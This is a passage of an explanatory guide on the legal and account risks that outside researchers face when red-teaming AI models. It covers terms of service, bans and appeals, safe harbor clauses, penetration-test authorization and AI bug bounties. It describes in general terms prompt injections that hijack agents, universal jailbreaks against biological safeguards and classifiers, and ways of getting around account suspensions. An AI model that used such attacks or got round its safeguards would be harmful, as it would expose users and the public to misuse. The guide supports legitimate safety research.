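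Anthropic's consumer terms contain a broader clause, which bars conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this covers an accurate paper that embarrasses the company. Anthropic may never use the clause that way, but a researcher can't tell from the wording. The terms also require users to cover Anthropic's losses, including reasonable lawyers' fees, from an actual or alleged breach. OpenAI requires something similar only from businesses and organizations, and only for claims by third parties. A university that opens an OpenAI account in its own name may therefore take on a liability that a student with a personal account does not.

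Google, Meta and Midjourney had comparable rules when Longpre and colleagues reviewed them in early 2024. Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's right to the model if the user relied on its outputs in intellectual property litigation. Midjourney warned anyone whose knowing infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Cohere, by contrast, allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks on its API if the tester reported any prohibited output immediately, although Longpre and colleagues noted that it made no explicit legal promise. These versions are more than two years old, so anyone testing Gemini or Midjourney today needs the current ones.

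A company's general statement of support for research does not protect researchers the way an exception to its rules would. OpenAI said in its Sharing & Publication Policy that it was important for the wider world to be able to evaluate its products, but when Longpre and colleagues wrote to its address for research papers to ask how this fitted with the Usage Policies, they received no answer. Researchers also can't safely rely on what others have got away with. The group found that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules, but under the current terms it can still enforce a rule it has previously ignored.

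### From a flagged prompt to a closed account

Enforcement normally begins with automated monitoring. Anthropic has a Safeguards Team for this, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described a mix of automated systems and human reviewers. A tester may first notice enforcement when an answer is missing. Anthropic states that a blocked output does not by itself indicate a violation. Outsiders often can't tell what stopped the answer. The model may have refused, a separate filter may have caught the prompt, or the app may have cut off the reply. A careful tester records the time and exact wording of every block for her results and for a possible appeal.

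Anthropic and OpenAI may warn a customer about a violation, but neither promises to. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access", and its consumer terms let it suspend access without notice. OpenAI can suspend an account if the customer breaks its rules, if it must do so to comply with the law, or if the customer's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone, even if that use breaks no rule.

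Anthropic's consumer terms also allow it to train models on material it has flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. This is a sensible way to repair a model, but it could make the Test C researcher's jailbreak stop working halfway through her study.

A hidden restriction can damage a study more than an outright ban, because the tester will carry on and publish the wrong result. In 2026 Anthropic planned to covertly limit how far people could use its new model, Claude Fable 5, to develop competing AI models. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reported that the company changed course after AI researchers objected. "We’re changing Fable 5’s safeguards for frontier LLM development to make them visible," Anthropic told the magazine. The restriction was aimed at rival developers, and the episode involved no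 suspensions, but outside testers also need to know whether a hidden limit is affecting their results.

A suspended user can appeal to OpenAI's support team or through Anthropic's support center. This is an improvement on early 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of seven developers, not including Anthropic. But neither company's terms set a deadline for a decision or provide for a reviewer from outside the company. Anthropic says it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed only 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of those appealed. Many of the other appeals may have come from spammers and fraudsters who were rightly banned, so the figure doesn't show that the process is unfair or how researchers fared.

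### Why a ban can end a study

A company that wants to stop a test seldom needs to go to court, because it can close the tester's account immediately at almost no cost. Companies do sometimes raise such research in litigation. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. But OpenAI was the defendant in that case, and most researchers are never involved in a lawsuit.

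Suppose the company suspends the auditor in Test B after 3,000 of her 5,000 prompts and lets her back in a month later. Developers often retrain or adjust a model after release (Longpre, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, conference talk, 2024), so her last 2,000 answers may come from a different version, and she may have to start again. If the company never lets her back in, she cannot finish the study.

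A banned researcher has few ways to regain access. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to share their logins, and Anthropic expressly forbids them to give access to somebody it has banned. Opening a new account may break the terms again and, after a clear written order to stay out, could raise the question of unauthorized access under the CFAA. A formal dispute is slow and can recover little money. OpenAI requires up to 60 days of informal talks before most claims can go to arbitration, and users can avoid arbitration only by opting out within 30 days of opening the account. It limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's limit works the same way but counts only six months of payments.

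The best-documented case is Midjourney's repeated suspension of Reid Southen, the artist who showed that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Longpre and colleagues report that suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote the paper, which includes no reply from Midjourney, so the account is one-sided. The company might have answered that he was deliberately producing infringing images. Longpre and colleagues believe Midjourney changed its terms to deter research like his, but the clause they quote is about knowing infringement, which an image company has good reason to discourage. But that reason doesn't explain why Midjourney gave him no warning or explanation.

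### What a technical safe harbor would require

A legal safe harbor would not have kept Southen's account open. Longpre and colleagues drafted a separate commitment to protect accounts, the technical safe harbor. A company that adopted it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests, so it could not use a clause like Anthropic's on reputation against honest critics. It would also run an access program with independent and timely review of proposals, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate researchers it had penalized by mistake.

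One way to do this is to review researchers in advance. A company could let universities, public bodies and nonprofits decide who receives a research key for the API, and each organization would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a company will choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. They suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a United States program that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the partners.

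The other way is to review accounts after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues sketch a process that combines the two, starting with a registration form. Before testing, the researcher gives her name, API key, institution, collaborators, timeline and the prohibited topics she expects to touch. If the company's systems later flag the account, its staff look for the form. They check whether her institution is recognized, whether the flagged prompts match the declared topics and dates, and whether she has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a vulnerability too early. If she passes and the company still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it must give its reasons to her supervisor or institution. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get an answer within a fixed period such as 30 days.

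For Test C, the researcher would list chemical weapons as a topic on the form before sending the first prompt. The company's staff could then see that a run of alarming requests matched a declared study. They would still have reason to act if requests from the same account turned to how to buy the ingredients.

### When abusers claim to be researchers

Companies can object that every banned abuser will claim to be a researcher. Even if very few abusers lie, false claims could still outnumber true ones, because abusers vastly outnumber researchers. For example, a company might suspend 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to genuine researchers. If all 100 researchers appeal on the ground that they were doing research, and 1% of the other 99,900 users falsely claim the same, the company receives 999 false claims, or about ten for each true one.

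Suppose 100 researchers and 999 impostors ask a company to restore their accounts, all claiming to have been doing research, and its reviewers judge 90% of the claims in each group correctly. They would reinstate 90 researchers and about 100 impostors, so more than half the restored accounts would belong to people who lied. A company that foresees this may prefer to reject all such claims.

Registration before testing changes the numbers, because an impostor would have to prepare the lie before getting caught. If 80 of the 100 researchers and 10 of the 999 impostors had registered convincingly, there would be eight true claims for each false one among registered accounts. The same reviewers would then reinstate 72 researchers and one impostor. All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how hard it is to register falsely. A stolen university email address shouldn't be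 enough, so the sketch also requires a website and lets the company contact the institution.

The number of claims is a weaker objection. In this example the company receives 1,099 research claims for 100,000 suspensions, fewer than the roughly 3,600 appeals of all kinds per 100,000 bans implied by Anthropic's figures for late 2025. Restoring an impostor's account by mistake need not be very dangerous either, since the company can leave its filters on. The impostor gets back an ordinary account, which is less useful to them than the adjusted safeguards of a verification program.

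Registration doesn't help the 20 researchers who didn't register, and it may hurt them. Their claims are now mixed with 989 false ones, about 49 for each true claim, and reviewers will be tempted to dismiss them all. Some of these researchers will have found a flaw during ordinary use and had no study to register. Others will have no institution. Southen, an independent artist, might well have failed the affiliation test in a proposal that cites his case. A fair scheme would need another route for such people, perhaps through a nonprofit willing to vouch for them.

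The auditor in Test B has a different reason to hesitate. If she tells the company which account she will use and what she is looking for, it could treat that account differently, and her results would no longer show what other customers get. Her university could instead hold the form, with a reliable timestamp, and release it only if the company suspends her.

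## Choosing a channel: contracts, access programs and bug bounties

A researcher who gets a company's permission before she starts is much less likely to lose her account during a study. She can ask for permission through several channels, which differ in who grants it, what it covers, who pays and who controls the results. The table shows the usual arrangements, though a contract can change any of them.

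| Channel | Who grants permission | What the tester may test | Who pays | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted penetration test | The system's owner | The systems and methods named in the contract | The owner | Usually the owner |
| Researcher access program | The developer, after an application | Whatever the approved project and the ordinary terms allow | The developer, through free or cheaper use | Usually the researcher |
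| Evaluation by invitation | The developer, in a negotiated agreement | Whatever the two sides agree, sometimes including unreleased models | Varies | Whoever the agreement names |
| Public bounty | The developer, for anyone who follows the rules | A published scope | The developer, for each accepted report | The researcher, after giving the developer time to fix the flaw |
| Private bounty | The developer, for accepted applicants | A narrow challenge | The developer, for each success | The developer, under a confidentiality agreement |
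| Unpaid report | Nobody, unless a disclosure policy does | Only what the law and the terms already allow | Nobody | The researcher |

The last column matters most to anyone who hopes to publish. A private bounty may pay well for a finding but bar the researcher from describing it. Public programs vary too. Google asks for reasonable notice before disclosure but does not try to control what researchers disclose. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* sums up this position as "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic, in the May 2026 rules of its public bounty, asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before disclosing a finding.

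### Penetration tests and who can authorize them

A penetration tester breaks into a system, gives herself more privileges and moves from one machine to the next, much as an intruder would. In describing the cybersecurity safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Testers and their clients usually record that authorization in two documents.

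The scope document, which is part of the contract or attached to it, lists the systems to test, the methods the tester may and may not use, the dates and hours of the work, and whom to call if something breaks. For an AI product, it should also name the models and connected tools, cap the number of requests, and state which harmful topics the tester may raise and how she should handle a dangerous answer.

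The letter of authorization is much shorter. The owner uses it to confirm that the named testers may do the work between certain dates, and to give phone numbers for anyone who wants to check. The tester can show it to a security guard, a police officer or a hosting company that has noticed the attack. It protects her only if the person who signed it had the authority to give permission.

Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouses. In September 2019, two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night and set off an alarm. They showed sheriff's deputies their authorization letter, but the sheriff arrested them anyway. He maintained that the building belonged to the county and that the state could not authorize anyone to break into it. Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, reduced the charge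 to trespass and dropped the case early in 2020. The two men sued, and the county later settled.

An AI product can also have more than one owner. Suppose a small software firm makes the email assistant in Test A, runs it on Anthropic's Claude and hires a penetration tester. The firm can authorize attacks on its own code, servers and test accounts, but it cannot waive Anthropic's ban on unauthorized jailbreaking and prompt injection. The tester's prompts also reach Anthropic through the firm's API key. If Anthropic's monitoring flags them, Anthropic could suspend the key and shut down the assistant for every customer. The firm should therefore get Anthropic's written permission before the test, and the scope document should record who obtained it.

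Testers also increasingly use AI models as tools, which requires a different permission. Anthropic's verification program for cybersecurity relaxes Claude's safeguards for approved users, and in October 2026 the company divided it into three tiers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Defense Access is open to security teams and to individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Authorized penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which is not currently open to individuals. The third tier is for a few organizations that test high-risk systems such as power grids.

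The tiers make a large practical difference. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that involved planning and carrying out a multistage cyber operation. Without the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. An independent tester who does the same work as a security firm therefore has a much weaker tool.

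### Access programs and invited evaluators

In a researcher access program, a developer gives approved applicants free or cheaper use of its models, or access to data that ordinary customers can't see. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is one example. The usage policy still applies to approved applicants unless the developer agrees in writing to suspend it, so the researcher in Test C would need to ask for authorization to jailbreak the model as well as for the credits.

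The auditor in Test B may not need such a program, because 5,000 short prompts through the API are cheap. Applying would also reveal her audit to the company.

An invited tester gets deeper access, but she has to negotiate the terms. She may see a model before its release or work with engineers who can explain how its safeguards fit together. In November 2026, OpenAI announced such an arrangement with the security startup Cathedral Systems, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reported that Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, said OpenAI was "setting an important example by partnering with outside security firms", though Cathedral is one of those firms and not a neutral judge. The company being tested also chooses its testers, so a critic it dislikes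 may not be invited. Before accepting an invitation, a tester should ask whether the developer can veto publication and whether the agreement lets her report a result that embarrasses it.

### The main bounties

Bounties are open to many more people. The table covers the programs of three large developers, with the date of the rules or rewards for each. A dash means the company's rules or announcement give no figure.

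| Program | Scope | Jailbreaks | Highest reward | Open to | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (rewards of November 2, 2026) | Security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and other services | Excluded under earlier rules, unless they affect security | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Public | 409 reports, April 2023 to March 2026 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 25, 2026) | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | General jailbreaks excluded | $7,500 | Public | 6 reports by mid-2026 |
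| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program (July 9, 2026) | Biological safeguards of GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | – |
| Anthropic security bounty (May 7, 2026) | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Excluded; unpaid reports by email | – | Public | – |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 16, 2026) | Safeguards against biological threats | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | – |
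| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program (October 2025) | Rogue actions, data theft, and other security and abuse flaws in AI products | Excluded if they only produce prohibited content | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Public | More than $430,000 in total |

Google's figures come from its own announcement, as quoted by VPNHub. Microsoft, Meta and xAI each run bounties under their own rules, which anyone testing their models has to check separately.

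OpenAI's highest security reward has risen quickly. It was $20,000 until March 2025, when the company raised it to $100,000, as eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reported. The base amount is still $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding and up to $30,000 for other critical vulnerabilities in the core products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Bonuses now multiply it. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The published total implies another 1.15 for the highest level of the loyalty program:

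$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same multipliers turn $30,000 into about $51,577, OpenAI's example payment for an attack that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click. It would previously have paid $6,500 for that attack. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that these amounts are illustrations and that nobody has yet received the top one. Typical payments have been far lower. Shortly after the safety program opened in the spring of 2026, DIGIT found that OpenAI's security bounty had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. The new scale should raise that average, but the average is still a better guide than the maximum for a researcher planning her income around bounties.

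### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for flaws that create a meaningful risk of abuse or harm but are not security vulnerabilities. Its security bounty continues, and staff can move reports between the two programs. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) sorts the eligible risks into three groups.

The first group concerns agents, which are AI products that act for a user, such as by browsing the web or sending a message. OpenAI pays for attacks in which text from a third party reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's private information. It also accepts cases of an agent doing something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website, or taking another action that could plausibly cause material harm. The group includes risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting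 models to outside tools and data. Researchers who test those connections must also follow the terms of the tools' operators.

The second group covers OpenAI's proprietary information, including model outputs that reveal confidential details of how the model reasons. The third covers account and platform integrity. A researcher can earn a reward for showing how to defeat the controls on automated use, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, or get around a suspension. Flaws that give users access to data or features beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty.

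Permission matters a great deal in these last two groups because extracting a company's secrets and returning after a ban are among the riskiest things an outside tester can do under trade secret law and the CFAA. The safety program follows the security bounty's rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In an older copy of those rules, from when the top reward was $20,000, OpenAI authorized testing that complied with the rules and said they took precedence over its other agreements. It also told researchers to interact only with their own accounts. A researcher studying how suspended users return should therefore check the current rules, follow them and use test accounts. A researcher whose own account OpenAI has suspended shouldn't treat the bounty as permission to return.

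Reports about hijacked agents qualify only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so one success proves little about how reliable an attack is. Even ten trials can mislead a researcher. If an attack really works 60% of the time, she has about a one-in-six chance of seeing four or fewer successes and wrongly concluding that it doesn't qualify. She should run many more trials and report every failure.

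OpenAI's announcement does not explain why it chose 50%, but the figure lets staff reject false reports after far fewer tests than a lower one would. If an attack works at least half the time, five failures in a row should happen at most about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so staff who see five failures can reasonably doubt the report. For an attack that works one time in ten, they would need 33 consecutive failures to reach the same level of doubt.

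The rule has a drawback, because an attack that usually fails can still do serious damage. A criminal who sends a prompt injection with a 10% success rate to 1,000 people can expect to hijack about 100 agents. OpenAI's detailed rules seem to allow for this by accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show the result was no fluke, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A researcher with a dangerous attack that works 30% of the time should probably submit it anyway, with her records.

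OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks from the program, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may still pay for a flaw outside the three groups if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the report proposes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Such steps are much easier to propose for a missing confirmation screen than for a general tendency in a model's answers.

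### Private bounties for biological risk

OpenAI runs private campaigns to find jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. Earlier campaigns covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the company turned its campaign for GPT-5.5 into a continuing program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. GPT-5.6 has been the only model in scope since testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI pays the full reward only for a jailbreak that defeats a set of biosafety tests the company fixed in advance, but it may pay smaller awards for partial success.

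Anthropic runs a private bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, which its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines as techniques that reliably produce forbidden answers across a wide range of prompts. Participants try to get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. They get free access to a copy of the latest model and its classifiers for testing, so they don't have to risk their personal accounts.

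In return, they give up most of their control over the results. They may say the program exists and that they belong to it, but without Anthropic's consent they may not describe the classifiers or disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever they submit. The argument for keeping a method of extracting weapons information secret is good while the method works, but much weaker once it has stopped working.

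Anthropic has also opened a program on HackerOne where security researchers can submit jailbreaks that defeat the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Its announcement does not mention a reward.

### Why companies keep scopes narrow

The standard explanation is that a bug bounty pays for things a company can fix. In the older copy of its security rules, OpenAI says model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. It sends them to an unpaid feedback form. The explanation is partly right. An engineer can repair a faulty permission check in an afternoon and confirm that the repair worked. But after a company blocks one jailbreak prompt, a small change in the wording may bring the behavior back, and the company would not want to pay for every variation.

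Google based its early rules on a different argument, about how much harm the AI system adds. Google (2023) excluded from the scope of its AI reports harmful uses of its products that other tools already made possible, such as producing an answer that was already online. It also excluded problems it already knew about, and sent possible copyright violations to a separate reporting channel.

Neither argument supports excluding every jailbreak. Companies seem to at least partly accept this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have private programs that pay for jailbreaks when the technique is general and the information is dangerous. Anthropic has also published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, which could make them easier to price. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a working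 attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest grade, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, when nothing else could, would have been serious, but the same discovery would rate zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. A bounty built on this principle could ignore rude language and still pay for a broad technique that gives attackers something new. But each grade would require expert judgment, and a company that pays the rewards has an interest in grading low.

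The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that current scopes are too narrow and that all developers should pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also calls a 50% reproducibility requirement far too high, because a terrorist group needs only one successful attempt. That reasoning is sound for dangerous information, since an attacker can keep asking until the model complies. But according to its announcement, OpenAI applies the 50% rule to hijacked agents and handles biological jailbreaks in its private program. The post makes a stronger case for wider entry to the private programs, including a route for capable people with no formal record.

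By the time of the post, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Infosecurity Magazine counted 409 rewarded vulnerabilities in the security bounty over almost three years, or roughly a dozen a month. The post suggests that the safety program has rewarded so few reports most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the program or that OpenAI may interpret its scope narrowly to save money. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected the others. The post sensibly asks companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports.

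### The flood of AI-generated reports

Bounty programs have received many worthless reports. A person using a language model can write a plausible vulnerability report in minutes, but an engineer may need an hour to establish that the vulnerability doesn't exist. If each report takes an hour to check and one in 20 is valid, the company spends 20 hours checking reports for each real flaw it finds.

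The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, closed its bug bounty in January 2026. It had received seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said the closure was meant to "reduce the noise". On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google said that automated submissions were increasing and that the vast majority were invalid, and it promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The pause doesn't affect Google's separate bounty for AI products.

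GitHub kept its public bug bounty program but changed who earns the most from it. In July 2026, it announced a permanent, invitation-only program for researchers with a good record and set fixed payments for reports made on or after July 27 (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
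| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's new public bug bounty payments are at most half of the old ones at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding used to earn from $20,000 to more than $30,000. A researcher now needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low to qualify for the higher-paying VIP tier.

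GitHub also limits newcomers, who may submit up to four reports before they have to meet a quality threshold on HackerOne. Four reports are enough for someone with a serious vulnerability. A newcomer who finds only medium-severity flaws would need GitHub to accept all four to qualify for the invitation-only program, and one who finds only low-severity flaws has to meet the threshold first. The limit should keep out people who submit machine-written guesses in bulk, but it also makes an honest mistake more serious for a beginner.

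None of these companies objects to AI assistance itself. GitHub welcomes it if a human has validated the finding, according to a daily.dev summary of an earlier GitHub post. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI. OpenAI pays extra for a reliable demonstration. It raised its rewards a month after Google's pause, though it did not present the increase as a response to automated reports. Whichever company she reports to, a researcher should reproduce the flaw herself and put the evidence at the top of the report, because a tired reviewer may be looking for a reason to close it.

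### Where to take the three tests

Test A has the best choice of paid channels. If the email assistant is an OpenAI product, a message that makes it forward private documents falls within the first risk group of the Safety Bug Bounty, and the researcher could earn up to $7,500 if the attack works often enough. Google's program also pays for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data through its AI products. Anthropic's public bounty is harder to interpret, because it covers code and infrastructure but excludes "model content and responses", and a prompt injection involves both. Anthropic accepts reports about commands that get past the permission prompt in its coding tool, Claude Code, so an assistant that acts without the user's permission may well qualify. If another firm makes the assistant, she should report to that firm first, and also to the model's developer if the model seems to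 be at fault.

Test B has no dedicated paid channel at any of the three companies. Discrimination doesn't fit any of OpenAI's three risk groups, and Anthropic excludes the content of answers from its public bounty. The exception for discrete remedies is unlikely to help either. The auditor might find, for example, that the chatbot recommends a lower salary in 12% of its answers about women and 8% of those about men. No single answer proves the flaw, so a reproducibility rule designed for individual attacks can't be applied, and she can't name one faulty component for the company to replace.

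She can still report without being paid, through OpenAI's feedback form or Anthropic's email address for safety concerns about its models. Both channels are easy to use but give her little leverage if nobody replies. She is otherwise in a fairly strong position, since she needs neither special access nor a confidentiality agreement. The companies do not pay for this kind of work, which takes considerable time and statistical skill, so mostly people with a university salary or a grant will do it.

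For Test C, the public bounties offer nothing unless the jailbreak has some further effect on security or safety. The private programs could pay up to $50,000, but this researcher may not meet their conditions. Her jailbreak produced information about a toxic agent, which may be chemical, while both programs use biological questions. The jailbreak would have to work on a program's whole set of questions, and she would have to be accepted as a participant before she could submit it. If it fails on the biological questions, she is left with the same unpaid channels as the auditor.

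Applying before she starts testing gives her an authorized place to experiment and, at Anthropic, a free model to use. If she has already found the jailbreak, she should read the confidentiality agreement before sending any details, because signing it could take away her right to publish work she did on her own.

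## Writing and judging a safe harbor clause

A researcher who tests without a contract or an invitation depends for protection on what the company has promised to everyone. That promise is usually a paragraph or two in a vulnerability disclosure policy, and its wording determines whom it protects. A clause may protect someone who finds a security flaw in a login page but not someone who studies bias in a model's answers.

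### The parts of a clause

A complete clause has eight parts, although few companies include them all.

| Part | What it does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Gives permission for the research under the CFAA and similar state laws | The access may still be illegal, even if the company has promised not to sue |
| Section 1201 waiver | Gives up claims over bypassing technical locks | The company can bring a copyright claim instead of a hacking claim |
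| Exemption from conflicting terms | Suspends rules that forbid the research, such as a ban on jailbreaks | The company can sue for breach of contract |
| Promise not to sue or report | Rules out lawsuits by the company and complaints to the authorities | The researcher may have a good defense but still need a lawyer to present it |
| Help against other people's claims | Commits the company to confirm that it allowed the research | The researcher has to prove this alone |
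| Definition of good faith | Sets the test that the research must pass | The researcher can't tell beforehand whether she qualifies |
| Decision-maker | Settles disputes about good faith | The company may claim the decision for itself |
| Conditions on the researcher | Limit her methods, her use of data and what she publishes | Careless or destructive tests could qualify |

Authorizing a test protects a researcher more than promising not to sue. The CFAA forbids access without authorization, so a company that authorizes a test removes the central element of the offense. A prosecutor could still bring charges, but would have to show that the researcher went beyond what the company allowed. A promise not to sue binds only the company and doesn't change whether the access was authorized. Similarly, under Section 1201, bypassing a lock is circumvention only if the copyright owner hasn't allowed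 it, so a company that owns the work gives more protection by permitting the bypass than by promising not to sue.

GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, fits most of these parts into a few lines. It treats security research that follows its bounty rules as authorized under the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and grants a limited exemption from its site policies. It also promises not to sue researchers or report them to law enforcement over "accidental or good faith violations" of the rules. Without the word "accidental", a researcher who broke one minor rule by mistake could lose all protection.

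### The 2024 proposal

In a March 2024 paper and the open letter it accompanied, Longpre and 22 colleagues asked AI companies to adopt a legal safe harbor for research on how their models behave. Goldman reported in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* that they wanted the safe harbor to protect journalists and artists as well as researchers.

Under the paper's draft commitment, a company would not "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The ban on threats matters because a lawyer's letter costs the company little and may be enough to end a study. The company would also bring no claim for circumvention, treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, and waive any terms that prohibit it. If someone else took legal action, the company would take steps to make it known that the researcher acted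 in good faith.

In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid disrupting services or violating anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. Within these limits, they could study any behavior of the AI system, including behavior the usage policy forbids. The protection depends on what researchers do rather than where they work, an idea Longpre and colleagues took from a 2022 proposal for research on social media.

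None of the seven developers in the paper's comparison offered this much. The comparison credits OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere with partial protection, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney with none, although the paper's main text also mentions Google among companies with safe harbors. Meta's clause covered privacy and security problems in Llama 2, such as ways to extract its training data. OpenAI came closest. In January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was an improvement, but the word "academic" leaves independent artists and journalists unsure whether the clause applies to them.

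In their policies, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues argued that this left the companies free to stifle honest research, and they made removing the phrase the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

Anthropic has since expanded its program but kept that discretion. It had no public bug bounty in the 2024 comparison, but it moved its disclosure program to a public bounty in May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), dated February 14, still contains the phrase, as do the new bounty's rules. OpenAI's main change since the paper is its Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026. A company can widen its bounty without widening its legal promise, so a researcher should check that the safe harbor covers everything the bounty invites. The details for Meta, Cohere, Google, Inflection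 and Midjourney date from early 2024 and may have changed.

### The standard texts and two company policies

Many companies start from a standard text instead of writing their own. The advocates at disclose.io publish a free template that they intend companies to adopt with few changes. In November 2022, HackerOne launched its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a short statement that any of its customers could adopt (HackerOne, 2022). The definition of good faith in HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* closely follows the Justice Department's. HackerOne introduced its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which covers AI systems, in January 2026. The table compares these texts with the 2024 draft and with the policies of two AI developers, Anthropic and IBM (2025).

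| Text | Research covered | Authorizes the research | Conflicting terms | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, draft of March 2024 | Any behavior of the AI system | Yes | Waived for model research | Not the company alone |
| HackerOne, Gold Standard | Security flaws | Yes | Waived | Not specified in the clause |
| HackerOne, AI Research | Flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes in AI systems | Yes | Limited exemption | Not specified in the clause |
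| disclose.io template | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Limited waiver | The company defines it |
| IBM, February 20, 2025 | Security flaws | Yes | Waived | Not specified |
| Anthropic, February 14, 2025 | Technical vulnerabilities, but not testing of its models | No | Not waived | Anthropic |

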